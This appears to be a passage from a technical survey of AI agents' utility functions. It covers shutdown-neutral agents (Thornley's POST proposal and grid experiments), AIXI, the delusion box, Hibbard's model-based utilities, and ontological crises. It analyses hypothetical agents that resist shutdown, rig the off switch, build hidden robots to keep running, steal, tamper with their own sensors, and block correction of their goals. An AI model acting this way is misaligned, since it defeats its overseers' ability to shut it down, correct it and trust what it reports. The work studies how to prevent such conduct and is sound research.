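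It does so by making the agent act as if no one will ever press the switch. The agent values each first action by the number of paperclips it expects to make if it keeps running. Suppose the switch is already broken, and repairing it takes as long as making one paperclip. The agent expects to make 99 paperclips if it repairs the switch and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch broken. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that such an agent will make long-term investments even if it is very likely to shut down before they pay off. If it could either make 40 paperclips this morning or spend the morning building a machine that would make 120 by midnight, it would build the machine, even with a 99% chance of shutdown at noon.

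The method also gives the agent an odd incentive to influence when the switch is pressed. Suppose the steel for the day has an even chance of being good, for 100 paperclips, or bad, for 20. If presses are unrelated to the steel's quality, the agent expects 60. But if it can rig the switch to shut it down whenever the steel is bad, its expected utility rises to 100, because the steel is always good on the days when nobody presses the switch. The 2015 paper calls this "managing the news."

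### Preferences only between histories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, starts from the problem in the paperclip example. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short history and a long one. If its preferences are complete, any improvement to the long history gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The theorems behind this result assume completeness, so Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

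He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a history here is the number of steps before shutdown. POST has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of histories with the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two histories with different lengths.

Preference and lack of preference are both defined here by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

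Suppose two histories, short-1 and short-3, end after one step with 1 and 3 paperclips, and two others, long-2 and long-9, end after two steps with 2 and 9 paperclips. A POST-agent that likes paperclips always chooses short-3 over short-1 and long-9 over long-2. It chooses at random between any short history and any long one, even between short-1 and long-9.

No single utility function over the four histories can represent these preferences. The agent has no preference between short-1 and either long history, so the function would need $u(\text{short-1}) = u(\text{long-2})$ and $u(\text{short-1}) = u(\text{long-9})$. Then long-2 and long-9 would have the same utility, but the agent prefers long-9. Two separate functions, one for the short histories and one for the long ones, can represent the agent's preferences, as long as we don't compare utilities between them.

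The diner who has no preference between soup and either size of pizza shows the same pattern, but gaps like the diner's have limits. In Thornley's example, someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream might choose pistachio every time if the mint had raisins in it. The POST-agent's gap has no such limit, since no number of extra paperclips makes it prefer a long history to a short one.

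One objection to incomplete preferences is that the agent might complete them to protect itself from trades that leave it worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, as the diner can. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past events affect present preferences in this way. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

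### How the agent chooses when shutdown is uncertain

Thornley argues that outside the training environment, the agent never chooses between histories whose lengths are certain, because every option leaves some chance of shutdown at each step. This is a reply to the worry that an agent that picks at random between short and long histories would be likely to resist shutdown half the time. A competent agent must give every length some probability. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept any bet against that length, however bad the terms.

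So the agent chooses between lotteries, and POST has to cover lotteries too. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the agent can have preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. Suppose it also had preferences between lotteries that share some lengths but not others. Let A be $3 after one step for certain, and let B be $2 after one step with probability 2/3 and $5 after two steps with probability 1/3. The agent might prefer A because it prefers A's outcome whenever the two histories have the same length, and never prefers B's. But Thornley and colleagues construct a chain of six lotteries in which, by this reasoning, each is better than the next and the last is better than the first, so an agent that followed the reasoning consistently would have circular preferences.

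Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it. If you paid the person behind the counter a dollar to bias the wheel, you would be wasting your money. Similarly, an agent that has no preference between different lengths shouldn't give up anything to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality.

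Allowing and resisting shutdown might compare as follows for a paperclip maker, with resistance costing it one paperclip at the first step:

| | Chance of shutdown after one step | Paperclips in that case | Chance of shutdown after two steps | Paperclips in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of history. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the history is short, and 3 rather than 2 if it is long, so the neutral agent allows it.

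Reasoning case by case like this can lead to bad decisions. In an example from the philosopher James M. Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather have kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed one and no payment. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference, because it doesn't rank the long history in which it resists shutdown above the short one in which it doesn't resist.

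Neutrality alone often doesn't decide between two options. Suppose one investment pays $1 at the first step and nothing more, while another pays nothing at first and $3 at the second step. The first is better if the history is short and the second if it is long. With a few further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, by which the agent chooses the option $X$ with the highest total

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l),$$

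where $X_l$ is what the option offers if shutdown comes after $l$ steps, and $u_l$ is the agent's utility function for histories of that length. The first investment scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests for the longer term. In the paperclip case, allowing scores 4 and resisting scores 2.

The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the sum. Trainers can build fixed weights into the functions $u_l$, so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely, but the agent's actions can't change those weights. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any given moment, and who would still save for old age but wouldn't pay for protection. Unlike the agent under utility indifference, which acts as if shutdown will never come, this agent can take shutdown into account but acts as if it can't influence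 the timing.

### Training agents on a grid

Thornley and colleagues tested part of the proposal on small simulated agents. The most recent results are in the May 2026 version. Each agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent enters the square with a button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run.

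To make an agent choose between lengths at random, the trainers group 64 runs into a series and pay less for lengths the agent has already chosen often in that series. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.9. If an agent has made ten long runs in a row, the multiplier in the eleventh is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59, for another long run and 0.9<sup>−5</sup>, or 1.69, for a short one. The agent can't see which run it is in or remember earlier ones, so it has no way to alternate deliberately. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible, and Thornley and colleagues prove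 that every optimal policy does this.

They measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin collected, each for 131,072 runs.

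| Agents | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 ± 0.043 | 0.936 ± 0.010 |
| Reward that discounts repeated lengths | 0.995 ± 0.005 | 0.900 ± 0.011 |

An entropy of 0.2 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the delay button and took the coin worth 3. The other agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents and lost less than four percentage points of usefulness.

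Results were similar on eight other grids, including one where the longer run led only to a poorer coin. On a grid with a distant treasure, neither kind of agent learned to reach it, but those with the new reward still split their runs between the two lengths. Another experiment left out the division by $m$, a quantity that trainers of a real system might not know how to calculate. One coin was worth 1 and the other anywhere from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality, measured as entropy, stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, though an entropy of 0.5 can mean a split as uneven as 89 to 11. Stronger discounting or a longer series of runs pushed agents harder towards an even split but also made training unstable.

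An agent that delays its own shutdown half the time is a strange model of an agent that never resists. Thornley and colleagues didn't want it to always avoid the delay button, because this would show a preference for short histories, which might lead an advanced agent to misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off. They rely on the argument about lotteries to show that an agent that chooses randomly between known lengths will consistently accept shutdown when the lengths are uncertain. The experiments don't test this step, since the grids contain no chance events and no agent could give anything up to change the probability of an early end. Each agent also learned only one grid, so no single agent displayed the full pattern of incomplete preferences. Thornley and colleagues plan to train one agent on many grids, add random events, and replace the simple tables with neural networks.

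### Objections to neutral agents

The argument that the agent will allow shutdown works only if the agent would have to give something up to resist. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only off switch. The agent gives up nothing by blocking the switch, so neutrality doesn't prevent this. He recommends several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

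Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a harder case to Thornley. An agent that resists shutdown and survives learns that it is powerful, and a powerful agent can expect to make more paperclips. Suppose that resisting now gives 0 paperclips if the history is short and 10 if it is long, while allowing shutdown still gives 1 and 3. Neither option is better for both lengths, so neutrality doesn't decide between them, and the stronger rule favors resisting by a total of 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put almost nothing into resisting, which in his example raises its probability of surviving the first step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects evidence about whether people will let the agent continue to matter more than evidence about its power. These guesses about what agents will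 believe are plausible, but they give weaker support than the proofs provide elsewhere.

Neutral agents can also be reckless, because they don't mind bringing shutdown on themselves. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. On average, it earns $100 by working and $3 by stealing. But theft pays a dollar more whether the history is short or long, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley offers the reassurance that the agent will then let people switch it off and retrain it to dislike theft. This assumes that they notice in time and that the first theft does no lasting harm.

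This recklessness need not extend to other dangers. If shutdown means receiving a particular signal, a robot run over by a car hasn't shut down, and its history is as long as it would have been without the accident. The robot therefore still has a reason to look before crossing the road.

The problem of managing the news also arises here, in a new form. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails. After heads, the agent earns nothing more and runs for the full three steps. After tails, it will probably shut down after two steps, but if it survives it earns an extra $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown after tails. The robot doesn't change the agent's earnings in the shorter histories, but it raises average earnings in the longer ones from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them now include the extra $3. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it's free. Such behaviour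 violates independence, so the agent gives up that von Neumann-Morgenstern condition as well as completeness.

Thornley points out that the agent has to commit before the coin lands, because afterwards it has no reason to spend anything on resisting. Under the stronger rule, the agent would no longer build the robot if it cost $1. If it can build either a cheap robot in plain view or a slightly more expensive one in secret, it will choose the cheap one, which people can notice. All these replies depend on overseers keeping commitments expensive and watching for the cheap ones. Successors need oversight too. An agent that copies itself produces more neutral agents, but one that trains a new system to help it might produce a system that isn't neutral.

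Training may be the larger obstacle. Thornley intends neutrality as a defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals. Such failures usually happen because developers reward the wrong behaviour or because the agent learns the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and either problem could also prevent an agent from learning neutrality. Thornley and colleagues are more hopeful about training neutrality because it is a simple condition that doesn't depend on the details of what people value, but so far their only evidence for this comes from agents on small grids.

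## AIXI: ranking the histories an agent observes

The agents on the coin and pixel grids act in worlds whose states someone has already listed, but an agent that has to discover how its world works starts without that list. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealized agent of this kind, called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No physical machine can run it, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from rewards.

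AIXI's utility function ranks action-observation histories because AIXI has access only to its own actions and observations, not to the state of the world.

### The action rule

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and after $t$ steps the history is $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes the rule for the next action in three lines:

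$$a_{|h|+1} = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\; v_{|h|+1}(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $|h|$ is the number of steps in $h$. The history $ha$ is $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $hao$ is $ha$ followed by the observation $o$.
- $v_t$ is the value of a possible history, as the agent calculates it at step $t$.
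- $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after $ha$.
- $u(h)$ is the utility of $h$, between 0 and 1. In AIXI every observation includes a reward, and $u(h)$ is the latest reward.
- $w(|h|-t)$ is the discount on utility that arrives $|h|-t$ steps later.
- $\operatorname{argmax}$ picks the action with the highest value.

The second and third lines alternate as the agent looks ahead. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to a game of chess in which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent picks its best action on its turns and averages over the environment's possible replies. With two actions and two observations, looking ten steps ahead means evaluating 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) histories.

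The probabilities come from programs:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a(h))\,=\,o(h)} 2^{-|q|}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The sum includes every program that outputs exactly the observations in $h$, $o(h)$, when given the actions in $h$, $a(h)$, as input. The agent gets $\rho(o \mid ha)$ by dividing $\rho(hao)$ by the total of $\rho(hao')$ over all possible observations $o'$.

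The weight $2^{-|q|}$ is the Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed this way of predicting sequences in 1964. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

Suppose only three programs fit everything the agent has seen, with lengths of 10, 12 and 12 bits, so their weights are in the ratio 4:1:1. If the shortest program predicts that the next image will show a lit lamp and the other two predict a dark one, the agent expects a lit lamp with probability 4/6. If the image shows a dark lamp, the agent discards the shortest program and gives the other two equal probability. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any history, and no algorithm can always tell whether a given program will ever finish its output, so AIXI is uncomputable.

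*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the main result in AIXI's favour, which is that no other agent can expect a higher total reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But the weights depend on the choice of $U$, since a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Under a "dogmatic" prior, AIXI assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from one particular policy. If that policy is to sit still for a small steady reward, AIXI sits still and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Adding some deliberate exploration helps. Hibbard also points out that an average over all environments is a poor guide to performance in a particular one. For example, AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, so a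 car it drove would be unsafe to ride in.

### One format for every theory of the world

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may have nothing in common internally. One might calculate the paths of particles, another might track objects such as lamps and tables, and a third might print a stored list of images. The particle program may have no variable for "lamp", so a goal about lamps has no obvious meaning there. But all three programs output observations in the same format, such as images of 100 by 100 pixels. A utility function that counts bright images can therefore score every program's predictions, and it still works after the agent switches theories of the world.

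Another reason to treat these histories as the outcomes, according to Hibbard, is that an agent has no other information about what has happened. The format also allows path-dependent goals, such as a version of the lamp rule for images.

The drawback of ranking observed histories is that the agent cares about its perceptions and not about the things it perceives. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses a utility function over perceptions and describes this as perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves.

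### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) shows how this could affect behaviour by adding a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to turn the true observation into the one the agent receives. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

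Suppose an agent watches a lamp through a camera for ten steps and gets a reward of 1 for each image of a lit lamp. It can tend the lamp, which will then be lit 90% of the time, or it can leave the lamp off and tape a photograph of a lit lamp over the lens.

| Option | Expected reward | Expected moments with the lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| Tend the lamp | 9 | 9 |
| Tape the photograph over the lens | 10 | 0 |

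The agent uses the photograph. It can predict perfectly well that the lamp will be dark, but its utility function contains only images.

If the agent isn't sure that the trick will work, and expects no reward if it fails, it needs to be more than 90% confident. Ring and Orseau derive a general threshold. Let $P$ be the probability that a working box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward for acting normally if it does. They make the comparison as hard as possible for the box by supposing that, if there is none, normal action earns the maximum reward of 1. The agent still uses the box once

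$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.9$ the threshold is about 0.91. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, which an agent with a dogmatic prior might never do. The conclusions are presented as arguments and not as full theorems, but the reasoning doesn't depend on AIXI's particular prior.

Other goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, one agent gets a utility of 1, halved for every step it takes, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will use the box as long as the probability that it works is above 1/128. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will have the box produce something monotonous. An agent that seeks knowledge has no interest in keeping a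 lamp lit, but it is the only one that avoids constant use of the box, because the output of a program it wrote itself teaches it little about the world.

An agent with the box may still have reason to act. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a box has the same best policy as an agent that wants only to preserve its code, because once it can give itself full reward, the only remaining threat is that something will change or delete its code.

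AIXI-like agents can also rank their own actions, so a designer could subtract points for covering the lens. But the agent might instead point the camera at a painting or alter the image file, and the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard starts his solution from the observation that people care about things they can't currently perceive. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his model of the house, which he built from earlier observations. Watching a film doesn't change the model, because he knows the film is make-believe.

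He therefore calculates utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model from its history:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program $q$ produces the observations in $h$, given the actions, and $\rho(q)$ is again $2^{-|q|}$. These programs can include chance events, so a single program can model an uncertain world. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Suppose a second program is two bits longer but produces them with probability 0.5. Its prior is a quarter as large. If we scale the first program's prior to 1 and multiply each prior by the corresponding probability, the first program scores 0.128 and the second scores 0.125, so the shorter program ranks slightly higher.

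The agent then assigns utility to what happens inside the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $q_0$ is the chosen model, and $z$ is one possible sequence of its internal states. The function $u_{q_0}$ assigns a utility to each combination of such a sequence with the agent's actions and observations. The result is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each sequence given what the agent has done and seen. The utility function thus again ranks histories in the original sense of sequences of states, but the states now belong to a model.

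Suppose the lamp agent's model has one variable for the lamp and another for whatever covers the lens, and the agent's utility is the number of moments at which the lamp variable is "on". If the agent tapes up the photograph and leaves the lamp off, the model assigns zero probability to the lamp being on, however many bright images the agent receives. Taping up the photograph is now worth 0, and tending the lamp is still worth 9.

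In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain of three predictions out of four and has to guess the other, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it permanently replaces its observations with ones it makes up, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to replace them.

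During training, the agent can learn that the variable is separate from its observations. When it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something outside its sensors must have stored that value.

Hibbard acknowledges that the examples aren't a general proof. Both goals also directly reward correct guesses about the state of the environment, which makes observation unusually valuable. An agent that wants a lamp lit gains from looking only if what it sees could change what it does, such as whether it replaces the bulb. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, further observation has no value. The agent would then have no reason to protect its sensors, though it would also gain nothing by fooling them.

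### Finding the lamp in the model

The two-step method requires someone to state the goal before the model exists. In Hibbard's proposal, the utility function starts as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", perhaps with descriptions and photographs. The agent learns about its environment during a training period. A procedure then searches the model for the part that fits the specification, and the agent switches to the resulting utility function. This is easy in chess, where the programmer supplies the model, and impossible if the designers know nothing about the environment. Hibbard thinks that designers know enough about the physical world for the method to work there, but he leaves the matching procedure to other research.

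The specification may match nothing in the model, several things, or the wrong thing. If nobody covers the lens during training, the lamp and its image always change together, and a set of photographs of lit lamps fits both equally well. If the procedure picks the image, the agent will use the tape again. So the method avoids delusion only if the model separates the lamp from its image and the procedure picks the lamp.

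Mistakes in the model also become mistakes in the goal. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. One remedy is to recalculate the utility function as the model improves, and to translate the goal if an entirely new model replaces the old one, but an agent may have a reason to prevent this. In 2012, Hibbard proved under certain assumptions that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will keep its utility function, because it judges every change by the function it already has. He presented this as reassuring, since such an agent won't rewrite itself to enjoy delusions. In a later book, he explains the drawback that an agent whose utility function is only a first approximation may calculate that it will get more utility by its current function if nobody ever corrects that function.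 One solution he suggests in the book is to have one agent learn the model without acting, and another act on the finished model.

### Hypotheses that end early

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI in a different direction by letting utility be any continuous function of the action-observation history, not just a sum of rewards. Continuity means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition there may be no best policy. They are partly motivated by safety, because an agent that maximizes reward arguably has a reason to seek power whatever its designers reward. Their extension doesn't solve the delusion box problem, however, since utility still depends only on what the agent does and observes.

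The extension exposes a problem with hypotheses whose programs output a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can remove all of them, so they stay in the mixture. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to histories that begin with "on", but only 0.2 to those that begin "on, on" and 0.2 to those that begin "on, off". The remaining 0.1 belongs to hypotheses that predict nothing after the first "on". Wyeth and Hutter call this missing probability the semimeasure loss. Its value is undefined under a utility function over complete histories until someone decides what it means.

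They illustrate the problem with an agent that can choose between two actions at every step. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the payment arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on how one treats the missing remainder:

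| Treatment of the missing remainder | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dead and earns nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| The history continues in the worst possible way | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent ignores hypotheses that have stopped and rescales the rest | 1 | 2 |

If the end of a history means death, the agent receives the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and the total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. In the second row, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every later step, which adds 2/3. In the third row, the agent expects a reward of 2 at every step. Only an agent that treats the end of a prediction as death chooses the safe action. Hibbard's formula for $\rho(o \mid ha)$ belongs in the third row, because it divides by the total probability of the observations that the remaining programs predict.

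If the missing remainder is treated as death, designers can assign any utility to a history that stops, including one lower than that of every continuation. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's failure to predict goes together with a chance of dying. The choice of zero can also now change which action the agent prefers. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes action 1 worth −2 and action 2 worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it. A longer history loses more points than a shorter one, so this isn't the harmless change of zero point that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found that agents with only negative rewards can become suicidal.

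In the second treatment, the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it over the possible continuations and uses the lowest expected utility that results, a calculation called a Choquet integral. With this treatment, if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The death reading doesn't guarantee this when rewards can be negative.

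If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the two treatments agree. In the example, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would lower the value of action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3 and change the agent's choice, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities instead, but there seems to be no standard one.

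## The corridor that turned out longer: translating a goal into a new model of the world

Hibbard's agent assigns utility to things inside a model it has learned, so it needs a way to translate its goal when a new model replaces the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) works through a case small enough to calculate. An ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to an ontology it has replaced.

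The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Its sensors report whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has utility 1 and the others 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

Most people would say it should still go to the right end. But a program that carried over the cell numbers would stop at the fourth cell, one short of the wall. De Blanc therefore requires a translation to depend on how the two models work, not on their states' labels. The translation should match models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if they have nearly the same structure.

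### Making each model imitate the other

Both corridors are finite state models. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new state that the agent doesn't see directly, and produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state. The matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

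The translation is a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it may not exactly undo $\phi$.

One tests a pair of maps by translating a state of the new model into the old model, using the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translating the prediction back. The result, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ in matrix form, should be close to the new model's own prediction, $T_1^x$. The same procedure in reverse should use the new model to approximate the old model's predictions. Both models should also give similar sensor readings for states that the maps match.

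De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are equal and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. If a coin is fair and someone believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and someone believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits, so the divergence depends on which distribution is true.

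The divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The method looks for the two maps that minimize

$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The agent then values a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and averaging the old utilities, which mathematicians write as $U\circ\phi$.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. This kind of search can get stuck, and different starting points led to different answers. The best of ten runs gave this map:

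| New cell | Weight on old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map splits it almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end keeps its utility of 1, and the agent walks to the wall.

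### How much the translation loses

De Blanc says that after going from one ontology to the other and back, "we can nearly recover our initial information." This is true of both ends, which return to themselves with a weight of 1, and roughly true of the old inner cells, which do so with a weight of about 0.85. But the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a weight of only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as the cell on its left (0.360) or on its right (0.355).

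A better search could not remove this loss altogether. The return weights of the five new cells add up to 3.71, and no pair of maps could raise that sum above 4. This is because every round trip passes through one of the four old cells, and the weights from each old cell to the new ones add up to only 1.

The old model's predictions are inaccurate too. A step left from the middle cell leads to cell 2, but an agent using the old model to predict this would give cell 2 a probability of about 0.35 and the left end about 0.51.

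None of this harms an agent that only wants to stand at the right end, because it plans its moves with the new model and uses $\phi$ only to translate utilities. The loss would matter if the programmers wanted the agent to stay as far from both walls as possible. In a corridor of four cells, both inner cells are equally good, so the programmers would give each a utility of 1. In the new corridor, only the middle cell is as far as possible from both walls. But the translation carries over the programmers' numbers without their reason for choosing them, so it gives cells 2, 3 and 4 practically the same utility.

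De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is meant to open the subject. It works only for finite state models and is too slow for large ones. He leaves several problems open, including continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early reader thought it highly premature to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical questions remained. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The formula includes a comparison in each direction, which partly addresses the asymmetry, but de Blanc gives no argument in the paper that this is the right measure for translating goals.

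### A deadline of three moves

Suppose the corridor agent ranks histories instead of states, and assigns 1 to every history in which it reaches the right end within three moves and 0 to the rest. Getting from one end of a four-cell corridor to the other takes three moves, but a five-cell corridor takes four.

One could translate each history moment by moment. An agent that walks from the left end to the right end of the new corridor visits cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the old ontology, this history becomes either 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, with about equal probability. In both cases the agent arrives on the fourth move, so the history scores 0. Every other history that begins at the left end also scores 0, so the agent has no reason to set off.

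Both translated histories are also impossible under the old model. Each includes a step in which the agent moves but stays in the same inner cell, and the old agent could stay put only by walking into a wall. If the programmers had assigned utilities only to histories they thought possible, neither history would have a utility.

Perhaps the deadline should stretch to four moves. That depends on why there was a deadline, and on what the agent had got wrong. Suppose a door at the right end closes after 12 seconds, and the agent originally believed that the ends were 12 metres apart and that each move took it 4 metres in 4 seconds. It might have been wrong about its stride or about the corridor:

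| | What the agent believed | Its stride is shorter | The corridor is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the ends | 12 m | 12 m | 16 m |
| One move | 4 m in 4 s | 3 m in 3 s | 4 m in 4 s |
| Moves needed | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Time needed | 12 s | 12 s | 16 s |

If the stride is shorter, the agent can make four moves before the door closes, so the deadline should be extended to four. If the corridor is longer, the door still closes after three moves, so the deadline should stay at three. But the matrices contain no metres or seconds and are identical in both cases. The method therefore finds the same $\phi$ for both, and $\phi$ can't determine which deadline is right.

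Adding a counter of moves to the state would make the deadline a fact about the state, much as the memory bit did for the lamp. If the agent's sensors show the counter, any map that matches a count of 4 with a count of 3 has an infinite divergence, so the deadline stays at three moves. Hiding the counter removes that penalty, so the translated deadline would depend on whether the agent can see the counter, which has nothing to do with when the door closes.

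### Heat, diamonds and the trouble with atoms

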